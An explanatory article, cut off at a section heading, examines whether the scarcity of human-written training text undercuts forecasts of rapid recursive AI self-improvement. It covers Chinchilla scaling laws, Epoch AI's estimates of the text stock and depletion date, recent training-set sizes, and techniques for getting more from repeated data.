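# The limited supply of human-written training data as an objection to rapid recursive improvement in AI

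## The objection and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of what they know from text that people wrote. The supply of that text grows slowly, while the computing power that companies use for training grows far faster. Some researchers and commentators see this mismatch as a reason to doubt the prediction that AI systems able to do AI research will build better successors, which will build better ones still, until AI is far beyond human ability within a year or so. They argue that such systems would run short of material to learn from.

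### Pretraining and loss

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers cut text into tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token the author actually wrote would have received a higher probability. Nobody has to label or grade the text. In *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview with the OpenAI co-founder, Sutskever said the method works so well because there is a huge amount of such data and nobody has to think hard about which of it to use.

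Loss measures how wrong the model's guesses are. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is one half, and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Pretraining loss is the average of these values over text the model has not seen. A loss of 2 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

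Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with a formula that people now call the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built to test it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms. E is the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, because the next word in human writing is rarely fully determined by the words before it. A/N^a is the loss added when a model is too small to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^b is the loss added when it is trained on too little text. The constants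 A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published figure and found that the original constants were inaccurate because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these values, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, has a loss about 0.157 above the floor, E. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a hundred times as much compute could support ten times as many of each, and the excess would fall to about 0.069. If the text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have an excess of 0.075.

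Researchers have disagreed about how much more text a larger compute budget calls for. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using a tenfold increase in compute mostly for a larger model, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow equally. If compute grows ten-thousandfold, the 2020 advice calls for about ten times as much text and the 2022 result for a hundred times as much, which makes the data objection much stronger under the later result. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding directly with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This work is the source of the usual rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter,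 and the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues agrees with it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow because a and b are nearly equal.

The formula assumes that the model reads each token once. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula and found that it fits runs of the size it came from much better than runs with far more compute. The formula also treats a given shortfall of text as equally harmful to small and large models, but in the experiments in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the harm grew with model size. If that pattern holds at the frontier, the formula understates how much a shortage harms the largest models.

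### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a network with a score instead of text to copy. As Sutskever described it to Patel, the trainer gives the network a problem, and the network takes perhaps thousands of actions or steps of thought to reach a solution. A grader then scores the solution, and the training procedure uses that score to adjust every step. In this simple form, the network learns nothing until it has finished, so it uses a lot of computing power on each attempt and learns rather little from it.

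Pretraining requires people to write out the answer, whereas reinforcement learning requires them to supply a problem and some way to tell a good answer from a bad one. With reinforcement learning, a model can therefore earn a high score with an answer that no person has ever written. But the model must already succeed occasionally, because constant failure provides no information about what to change. Language models get that initial skill from pretraining.

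### Machines that improve machines

Recursive improvement is when an AI system helps build a better one, which is then more capable of building the next. Current models already assist the human programmers who develop their successors. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out the prediction that the whole pipeline will eventually run without those programmers. Whether the cycle then speeds up or gradually stops depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, compared with how much harder the next one is to find.

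A software intelligence explosion is the version of this process in which AI systems improve algorithms, training methods and data while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), puts its start at the point where a company would make about as much research progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. He expects ordinary scaling until that point, then very rapid gains in AI research, and only after that a phase in which AI learns the thousands of particular jobs that make up the economy.

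The idea of rapid recursive improvement is much older than language models, and data had little part in it at first. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" that would understand and rewrite its own source code. Both accounts attribute a machine's intelligence to its design. On this view, a clever machine can improve its design by thinking, and the only thing it needs from outside is hardware.

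Deep learning moved most of an AI system's ability from its code to parameters learned in training. Patel (2023) pointed out in *Will scaling work?* that a few hundred lines of Python are enough for the basic structure of a language model. An AI that writes a better version of that code still needs data to train the new network. Data thus became a third input to progress, alongside computing power and algorithms.

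### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the objection has five premises.

1. Language models get most of their ability from pretraining on text that people wrote.
2. Further gains from pretraining require fresh text, in amounts that keep pace with the model.
3. People produce text slowly, and developers will soon have trained on all of it that is worth using.
4. No other source of training can replace that text at the scale required.
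5. AI systems that do AI research cannot quickly get round the shortage, because better algorithms do not supply the missing data.

Therefore AI cannot quickly improve itself far beyond human level.

The scaling law supports premise 2. For premise 3, Nature reported in December 2024 an estimate that usable internet text grows by less than 10 per cent a year while training sets more than double, with the two lines meeting around 2028. Premises 4 and 5 are much harder to support. They are negative claims about methods that people are still developing, and most of the disagreement is about them. Each proposed way round the shortage denies at least one premise:

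| Proposed substitute | Premise it attacks | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Private text and newly commissioned writing | 3 (the text will soon run out) | There is enough of it, and the owners will part with it |
| Repeating the same text; better training methods | 2 (gains require fresh text) | A model can get much more out of each token |
| Text written by models | 4 (nothing can replace human text) | The new text teaches something the old text did not |
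| Self-play and reinforcement learning | 1 and 4 (ability comes from human text, and nothing can replace it) | Someone or something can check the answers in the fields that matter |
| Images, video and recordings of people at work | 4 (nothing can replace human text) | What a model learns from them carries over to reasoning and skilled work |
| Learning algorithms as economical as the human brain | 2 and 5 (gains require fresh text, and AI researchers cannot get round that) | Such an algorithm exists for computers, and AI can find it soon |

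A substitute for human-written data could be enough to start a software intelligence explosion even if it failed completely at teaching law or nursing. Such an explosion needs AI to become very good at AI research, much of which consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, where checking a result is often easier than producing it.

### Delay, slowdown and stop

The conclusion can mean three quite different things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

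The objection may mean that a data shortage delays human-level AI. Davidson, who is generally sceptical of the objection, finds this plausible. In his essay for Forethought, he accepts that limits on the amount and quality of text already reduce the gains from pretraining somewhat. He adds that there is plenty of code to learn from but much less data that demonstrates good research judgement. Such a delay would make recursive improvement start later, but it implies nothing about how fast improvement would be after that.

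The objection may also mean that progress is slower once AI is doing the research, because each round of improvement needs new data, while earlier rounds could use existing human writing. Estimates of the delay differ. Davidson would be surprised if the need for new data more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that small difficulties in gathering data would together add several years.

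The objection may also mean that progress stops near human level, because a model that copies people cannot surpass them. This argument has a mathematical basis, because loss reaches its floor E when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies of human writing. A perfect pretrained model would therefore imitate human writing perfectly, including its mistakes. But the argument doesn't depend on a shortage of text. Even with an unlimited supply, loss would fall to E and no further.

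The copying argument is also weaker than it looks. A model that imitates everybody has broader knowledge than any single person. Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. A scientist can read an experiment's result off an instrument and report it, while a model predicting the report has to work out what the instrument showed. Training by reward is not copying, so the ceiling does not apply to it. Even a system at the ceiling might be enough to start recursive improvement. Patel thought a model that reached the floor of the scaling curves could automate most cognitive labour, including AI research.

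### Who has made the objection

Patel's essay, from December 2023, is an early full-length statement of the objection, written as a debate between an invented Skeptic and Believer. The Skeptic starts from a rough extrapolation that training an AI to reliably write a scientific paper would take 10^35 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). At 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute requires about 6 × 10^17 tokens. The Skeptic says this is 100,000 times more than is available, and that no one-off gain from rereading text or adding images could close the gap. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on what counts as usable text. The Skeptic's figure implies a stock of about 6 trillion tokens, whereas Nature reported a year later an estimate of 3,100 trillion for all text on the internet, regardless of quality.

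The Skeptic also doubts self-play, because original reasoning offers no signal like the win or loss that ended each game played by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The Believer replies that models need only be better at judging reasoning than at producing it, and that training by reward becomes practical once a model gets a hard problem right one time in a hundred. Patel's own estimate, at the end of *Will scaling work?*, was a 70 per cent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the Skeptic was right. He saw little hope for the models if self-play and synthetic data (training data produced by models) both failed.

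Parts of the debate are out of date. In 2023, the Skeptic could still say that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning increases a language model's underlying abilities. Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train heavily with reinforcement learning, and Davidson credits such techniques with keeping up the pace of progress in 2025 despite the limited supply of good internet text.

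The objection reached a much larger audience a year after the essay, when Sutskever spoke at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) had announced that a paper he co-wrote would receive a Test of Time award there. Computing power keeps growing, he said, but "we have but one internet". He spoke of "peak data" and compared training data to fossil fuel, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*. He predicted that pretraining as people then practised it would end, though people have often quoted the talk as a prediction that AI would stall. He accepted something close to the objection's first three premises but rejected its conclusion. He named AI agents, synthetic data and more computing at the time of use as possible ways forward, and he had founded a company that year to build superintelligence.

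Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had gone further in February 2024, in remarks that Nature quoted: "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on language". He was objecting to the kind of data, so a larger supply of text would not have met his objection.

More recent sceptics have moved in a similar direction. Patel now expects models to need enormous numbers of recorded demonstrations by human experts in every field they must master. Reed argues that much of what AI research requires is unwritten know-how or depends on studies that nobody has run yet. Davidson's essay calls this a shortage of coverage rather than quantity. It is in some ways a harder problem, because even a model that learns more efficiently from the internet cannot learn what the internet does not contain. Few of these sceptics argue that progress will stop, however. Transformer found that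 the two camps disagree mostly about timing. One expects the world to start changing within months of AI automating its own research, while the other expects the necessary breakthroughs to take five years, 20, or longer.

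## How much human text exists and when training will have used it

The objection's third premise, that developers will soon have trained on all the human text worth using, rests mainly on one estimate. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. They gave an 80 per cent chance that the largest training runs will reach that size between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year. The team worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, and its estimate is the source of the 2028 date that Nature reported.

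### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues used Google's search index as a stand-in and estimated its size from word frequencies. They measured how common each of 100 words is in a large sample of web text, then looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was about 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

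The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Combined with the estimated number of web pages, these central values give a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which accounted for the uncertainty in each number, had a median of 510 trillion and a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens.

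As a check, they also estimated the amount of text from the number of internet users instead of web pages. User statistics from the big platforms suggest that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. The team scaled that by the number of internet users in each earlier year and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens. They treat this as an upper bound because it includes text that search engines can't reach.

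The stock grows slowly. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old links stop working nearly as fast as new pages appear, or because Google drops the pages it finds least useful. The number of internet users rises by 2 to 4 per cent a year. The team used this somewhat conflicting evidence to estimate growth of between 0 and 10 per cent a year.

### From raw text to usable text

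Villalobos and colleagues based their adjustment for quality on two earlier experiments. In the first, researchers removed duplicates and poor pages from Common Crawl to make RefinedWeb, a dataset of 5 trillion tokens, and found that models trained on it beat models trained on curated collections. In the second, Marion and colleagues got their best results after cutting the raw web data to about a tenth of its original size. Villalobos's team concluded that between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on.

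The second adjustment raises the estimate, because a model can learn more from a text by reading it several times. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition can make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues used 3 to 5, because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes.

The midpoints of these ranges leave about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. Training on this text repeatedly raises the effective stock to about 400 trillion. The published estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Most of the effective stock is therefore repetition, and perhaps 75 to 100 trillion tokens of it are distinct text.

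### How fast training uses it

The simpler of the team's two projections extrapolates past growth in training datasets. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, dataset size grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest dataset in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens. Four more years of growth at that rate would make the largest dataset 33 times bigger, or 330 trillion tokens, in 2028.

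The other projection starts from computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total compute C is therefore

C = 6ND

Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20. Substituting this gives

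C = 6D²/20, and so D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10^28 operations calls for about 400 trillion tokens and a model with 20 trillion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues expected a run of that size in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Because the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, it should grow about 2.2-fold a year, close to the historical rate of 2.4-fold. The final forecast gives equal weight to the compute-based and historical projections.

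Both versions of the calculation change if developers overtrain, meaning they use more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. They do this because a smaller model costs less to run, and for a popular model the saving may outweigh the extra cost of training. Meta's Llama 3 70B had 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the optimal ratio. With fivefold overtraining, the 20 in the formula becomes 100. A given amount of compute then requires 2.2 times as much text, and a run needs a fifth as much compute to use up a given stock. Since compute grows about fivefold a year, developers use up the stock one year sooner, in 2027. Hundredfold overtraining brings the date forward by nearly three years (log 100/log 5), which matches the team's own result of 2025 for that case.

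Villalobos and colleagues used a simple economic model to study how much overtraining would maximise a company's profit. In it, demand for an AI system rises with the system's quality and falls with its price. The most profitable amount of overtraining ranged from almost none to about a hundredfold, depending on how strongly customers responded to quality and price.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

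An earlier version of the forecast had a much closer date. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. It counted about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, split roughly evenly between web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The estimated stock later rose fivefold because researchers found that well-filtered web text can work better than curated text, and another two to five times because models can usefully train on the same text more than once.

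The revised estimate of the stock is about 30 times as large as the earlier one, but the date moved by only four years because demand, growing 2.4-fold a year, rises thirtyfold in 3.9 years. At that rate, the tenfold range in the current estimate amounts to only two and a half years of uncertainty about the date. Evidence that dataset growth has slowed would therefore weaken the forecast much more than finding more text would, unless the amount found were very large.

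### Training runs in 2025 and 2026

Some developers publish the size of their training data, which gives some evidence on that point. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from an Epoch AI database. For 2026, the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, and the total for GLM-5 comes from *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, a newsletter article on Chinese models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports training on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, in addition to the roughly 16 trillion used for the earlier Kimi K2.

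| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | 2025 | 23 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 2026 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | about 31, partly images |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 |

From Llama 3 to Qwen3, a year later, the largest disclosed dataset grew 2.4-fold, exactly matching the trend. At that rate it would have reached 86 trillion tokens after another year, but the largest 2026 figure in the table is 33 trillion. (Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, but that figure has no stated basis, and the entry for a smaller model released the same day is 23 trillion.) The totals also include text that humans didn't write. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company's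 Claude models learn partly from internally generated data (Sataua, 2026, *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*).

Most of the models in the table used far less compute than the strongest ones. OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing dataset sizes by the time of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so for such models one has to estimate the size from compute. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If all of that compute had gone into pretraining, the compute-optimal dataset would have been 41 trillion tokens. Fivefold overtraining would have required 91 trillion, close to all the distinct usable text in the estimate. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which implies 22 trillion tokens at the optimal ratio.

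Training runs would need a hundred times Grok 4's compute to reach the 5 × 10^28 operations at which the stock runs out. At fivefold growth a year, that takes just under three years, which again gives 2028. But Grok 4 remained the largest known run well into 2026, so either growth has slowed or companies are keeping their larger runs secret.

Disclosed datasets may have levelled off in size because good text is already getting scarce, or because companies found better uses for their computing power. Token counts alone can't show which explanation is right. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find more efficient training methods before they commit to a long pretraining run.

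The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is also harder to apply than it was. It comes from models that use every parameter on every token, but many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. According to DeepSeek, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them per token. Its 33 trillion training tokens come to 21 per parameter if all parameters are counted and 673 if only the active ones are. Under the rule, the model is almost exactly compute-optimal by the first count and 34 times overtrained by the second.

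The 2024 forecast is still the one generally used. In August 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cited Epoch AI's date for when human text will run out. Recent entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* cover chips, spending and the use of AI, not the supply of text.

### Blocked and AI-written pages

The estimate counts text whether or not developers are allowed to use it. Many publishers now ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away from their sites. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, found in 2024 that such requests covered about 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, and about 28 per cent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Contracts and terms of use also restrict access, and *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes access to digital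 information as increasingly conditional.

Even if publishers withdrew half of all usable text, demand growing 2.4-fold a year would reach the limit only about nine months sooner. The loss in quality could matter more, since the sites that block crawlers tend to be the most carefully produced.

Some of the web is no longer human text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl through an AI detector for the Pew Research Center. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10 per cent showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 per cent, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026). The detector makes mistakes. It flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages from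 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In the first half of 2026 it flagged 9.4 per cent of .com pages but only about 1 per cent of .edu and .gov pages.

Removing a tenth of the stock would bring the forecast date forward by about six weeks. The 35 per cent matters more, because it means that the supply of human text grows more slowly than the number of pages. Developers also have to find and remove the unwanted pages. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek filtered its web data for V4 to remove mass-produced and templated text.

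People may also be writing less in public. *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes the decline of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. New questions peaked at more than 200,000 a month in 2014 and had fallen below 50,000 a month two years after ChatGPT appeared. A study of 24,304 active contributors found that the most skilled and reputable were especially likely to leave. The lost text is a tiny fraction of the web, but worked answers to new programming problems are unusually good training material, and old answers go out of date as software changes.

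### Books, private text and paid writers

AI companies have also looked for text outside the web. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. According to an internal document, the aim was to "destructively scan all the books in the world" (Washington Post, reproduced in Price, 2026, *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan*). A US federal judge ruled that training on legally purchased books was fair use, and Anthropic settled separate claims about books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Amazon does the same kind of scanning. 404 Media reporters hid a tracking device in a book and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas (*We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*).

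Scanning books would add only a modest amount of text. In one large collection of digital books that Villalobos and colleagues examined, the average book had 587,000 characters, or about 140,000 tokens, so a million books provide 0.14 trillion tokens. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books. Scanning all of them would yield about 18 trillion tokens, which is half of a current training set, and would delay the date when training will have used the available text by two or three months. Scanning may still be worthwhile, since many books contain expert knowledge that nobody has put on the open web.

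Private text is far more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and other closed platforms hold roughly 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as much. Adding both to the web text would delay the point when training has used the whole supply by about a year and a half. They doubted that this would happen because training on private messages would seriously breach privacy, the text is probably worse than ordinary web text, and rival companies each control part of it.

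Companies could also pay people to write. The team calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That would nearly double the supply of distinct usable text, but if demand kept growing at its old rate, it would absorb the added text in about nine months. Paying for writing makes more sense where a small amount of expert material fills a particular gap.

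### Shortages by language

The supply of text differs greatly between languages. Chinese makes up 1.3 per cent of web content and English nearly half, according to figures Stan reports from the tracking firm W3Techs. If Chinese had the same share of tokens, the indexed web would hold about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese, of which 1 or 2 trillion would pass the quality filter. Much Chinese writing is in closed apps such as WeChat, whose owner does not share it with outside developers, and Chinese publishers have begun to prohibit AI training on their works. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, health care and finance.

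Even so, the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who train on text in many languages. Most of what a model learns about mathematics or programming doesn't depend on the language of the text. A shortage of text in one language therefore limits what a model learns about local law, institutions and culture much more than it limits general ability.

Each language's share of the web is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues found estimates for English from 20 to 59 per cent. If the true figure is 20 per cent instead of the 45 per cent in Common Crawl, the whole web could be 2.25 times as large as they estimated, but training would use up the available text less than a year later than they projected.

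### How useful the remaining text is

The largest gap in the estimate is how useful the text is for training. Villalobos and colleagues could define quality only by results, calling one dataset better than another if it produces a better model at a similar size. That definition can't be used to rank text that nobody has trained on yet. The range of 10 to 40 per cent comes from a handful of filtering experiments, and the right cut-off probably changes as text becomes scarce, since a developer with no fresh text left might accept pages it would once have thrown out. Counting tokens also gives equal weight to a proof and a product description of the same length, although a model learns very different things from them.

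The Chinchilla scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much more text could still reduce a model's loss, if the law holds far outside the range of its experiments. Limited data adds 0.075 to the loss at 1.4 trillion tokens but only about 0.011 at 300 trillion, so most of the improvement in loss that more text can bring would come before the stock runs out. The law does not show which abilities depend on the remaining 0.011.

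Pretraining could also continue after developers have used all the available human text. Villalobos and colleagues used the same scaling law to calculate the effect of holding the text at 300 trillion tokens and only enlarging the model. They found that this could improve models as much as up to a hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text, but it would take a hundred to a thousand times more compute. They expected progress to continue this way for three to six more years, slowing before it reached a plateau.

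The team did not expect the plateau to happen. In 2022 they estimated about a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of AI by 2040. In 2024 they predicted that once text became scarce, companies would spend far more on synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning, and that these efforts would succeed.

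## Getting more from the same text by repetition and better training

A developer that has trained on all the text it can get can still use more computing power by training on the same text again, enlarging the model, or training several models and combining their predictions. Repetition and larger models stop helping fairly soon under ordinary training methods, so researchers have recently looked for methods that keep the extra computing power useful.

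### The value of repeated text

Muennighoff and colleagues, whose results Epoch AI used when it adjusted its forecast for repetition, studied the problem in 2023 with models of up to 9 billion parameters and runs of up to 900 billion tokens. For a given amount of computing, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. After that, each extra pass helped less and less. They described the decline with a formula for effective data, D′, which takes the place of D in the Chinchilla scaling law:

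D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Lovelace and colleagues explain that the constant R* controls how quickly repeated data loses value. Muennighoff's team found that R* is about 15.4, which makes each pass worth about 6 per cent less than the one before.

With four passes, R is 3 and e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823, so D′ = U × (1 + 15.4 × 0.177), or 3.7U. Four passes are therefore nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text. With 40 passes, R is 39 and D′ is 15.2U. Another 40 passes would raise D′ only to 16.3U, and no number of passes can raise it above 16.4U. Going from 4 passes to 40 takes ten times as much computation and increases D′ about fourfold.

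Even that is optimistic for ordinary training, because extra passes can make a model worse, while the formula implies that they always help at least a little. Muennighoff's team knew this and excluded most of the runs where it happened from their fit.

### Overfitting and weight decay

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model one could build from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, so that they could train with far more computing than is normally used for that amount of text. Their baseline was the standard approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model, with the number of passes tuned for each model size.

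With the standard recipe, the loss on unseen text began to rise after too many passes, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. This is overfitting, in which a model memorises accidental details of its training text that don't help it predict other text. The lowest loss the recipe reached was 3.75.

Much of the trouble came from a setting that developers usually copy from earlier work. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that a pattern lasts in the network only if the text keeps reinforcing it. The usual strength is 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that their larger models needed 3.2, more than 30 times as much. With that change, and with the learning rate and number of passes tuned again, bigger models were better at every size they tried. The losses followed a simple curve:

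L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Here N is in billions of parameters. Doubling the model's size roughly halves its distance from the limit of 3.43, so a single model gets close to that limit quickly as it grows. The limit is an extrapolation from four model sizes, though repeating the extrapolation with different random seeds moved it by at most 0.02.

### Several models instead of one

A group of models can beat that limit. Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text, and averaged their predictions. Averaging just three models gave a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One proposed explanation is that text often contains several clues to the next word, and a single network tends to rely on one of them, while networks with different starting values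 learn to use different ones.

Models in such a group, called an ensemble, work best when trained for more passes and with less weight decay than a model working alone, because their individual errors partly cancel out. This tuning lowered the estimated limit for an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27. Also letting the size of each model grow without limit lowered the estimate to 3.17.

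The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match a loss of 3.17. That figure comes from a curve fitted to the limits of other fitted curves, so it is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. The best ensemble the team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75. A good part of this reduction came from strong weight decay, since the best single model achieved a factor of 2.09.

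An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computing power to run as one of its members, which would matter for a product with many users. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, removes most of that burden. Kim and colleagues had an eight-model ensemble generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size, so it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain. The generated text only transferred what the ensemble had already learned.

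Q Labs, a research company, runs NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest on the same problem. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing, and the lowest loss wins. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that collects many models from a few long training runs instead of training each one from scratch. The learning rate rises and falls in cycles. Each time it falls, the model settles and the program saves a copy. When it rises again, the model moves towards a different solution. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the previous one. Finally, the program uses held-out text to weight each copy's predictions, often favouring copies that are mediocre alone but correct the others' mistakes.

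This method needed about 56 passes over the text to match an ensemble of eight separately trained models, which took 256. After 960 passes, its loss equaled what the contest's reference recipe would reach with 12.9 times as much text. The 12.9 figure isn't comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because they measured their saving against a baseline that already repeated its data. The conventional eight-model ensemble scores about 10 on the contest's scale.

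### Hidden words and diffusion models

Some researchers have tried diffusion language models. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from what is left on both sides. Because different tokens are hidden each time, one passage supplies many different exercises. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* that such models get more out of repeated text than ordinary models, which predict each token from the ones before it.

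Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether the advantage survives when the ordinary model also has strong weight decay. They trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model's loss | Diffusion model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Stronger weight decay removed the diffusion model's lead. The ordinary model's small lead in the lower row means little, because the loss reported for diffusion models is an upper bound on their true loss. The two kinds of model were also about equal at two other sizes. Most of diffusion's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with an ordinary model that was overfitting badly.

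Hiding tokens still helps a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and added the two losses. Both times, the model predicted the next token from left to right. At 1.4 billion parameters, adding the hidden-token version reduced the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and it helped at every model size with all five random seeds. They estimate that the method is equivalent to having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much unique text. The gains came mostly where the preceding text had messy or unusual features, such as rare names and mixed scripts.

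Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test made up of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45 per cent to 55 per cent, or from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better. The ten-point gain sounds much more impressive than the change in loss, but models this small are too weak for us to learn much from such tests.

### Practice without language

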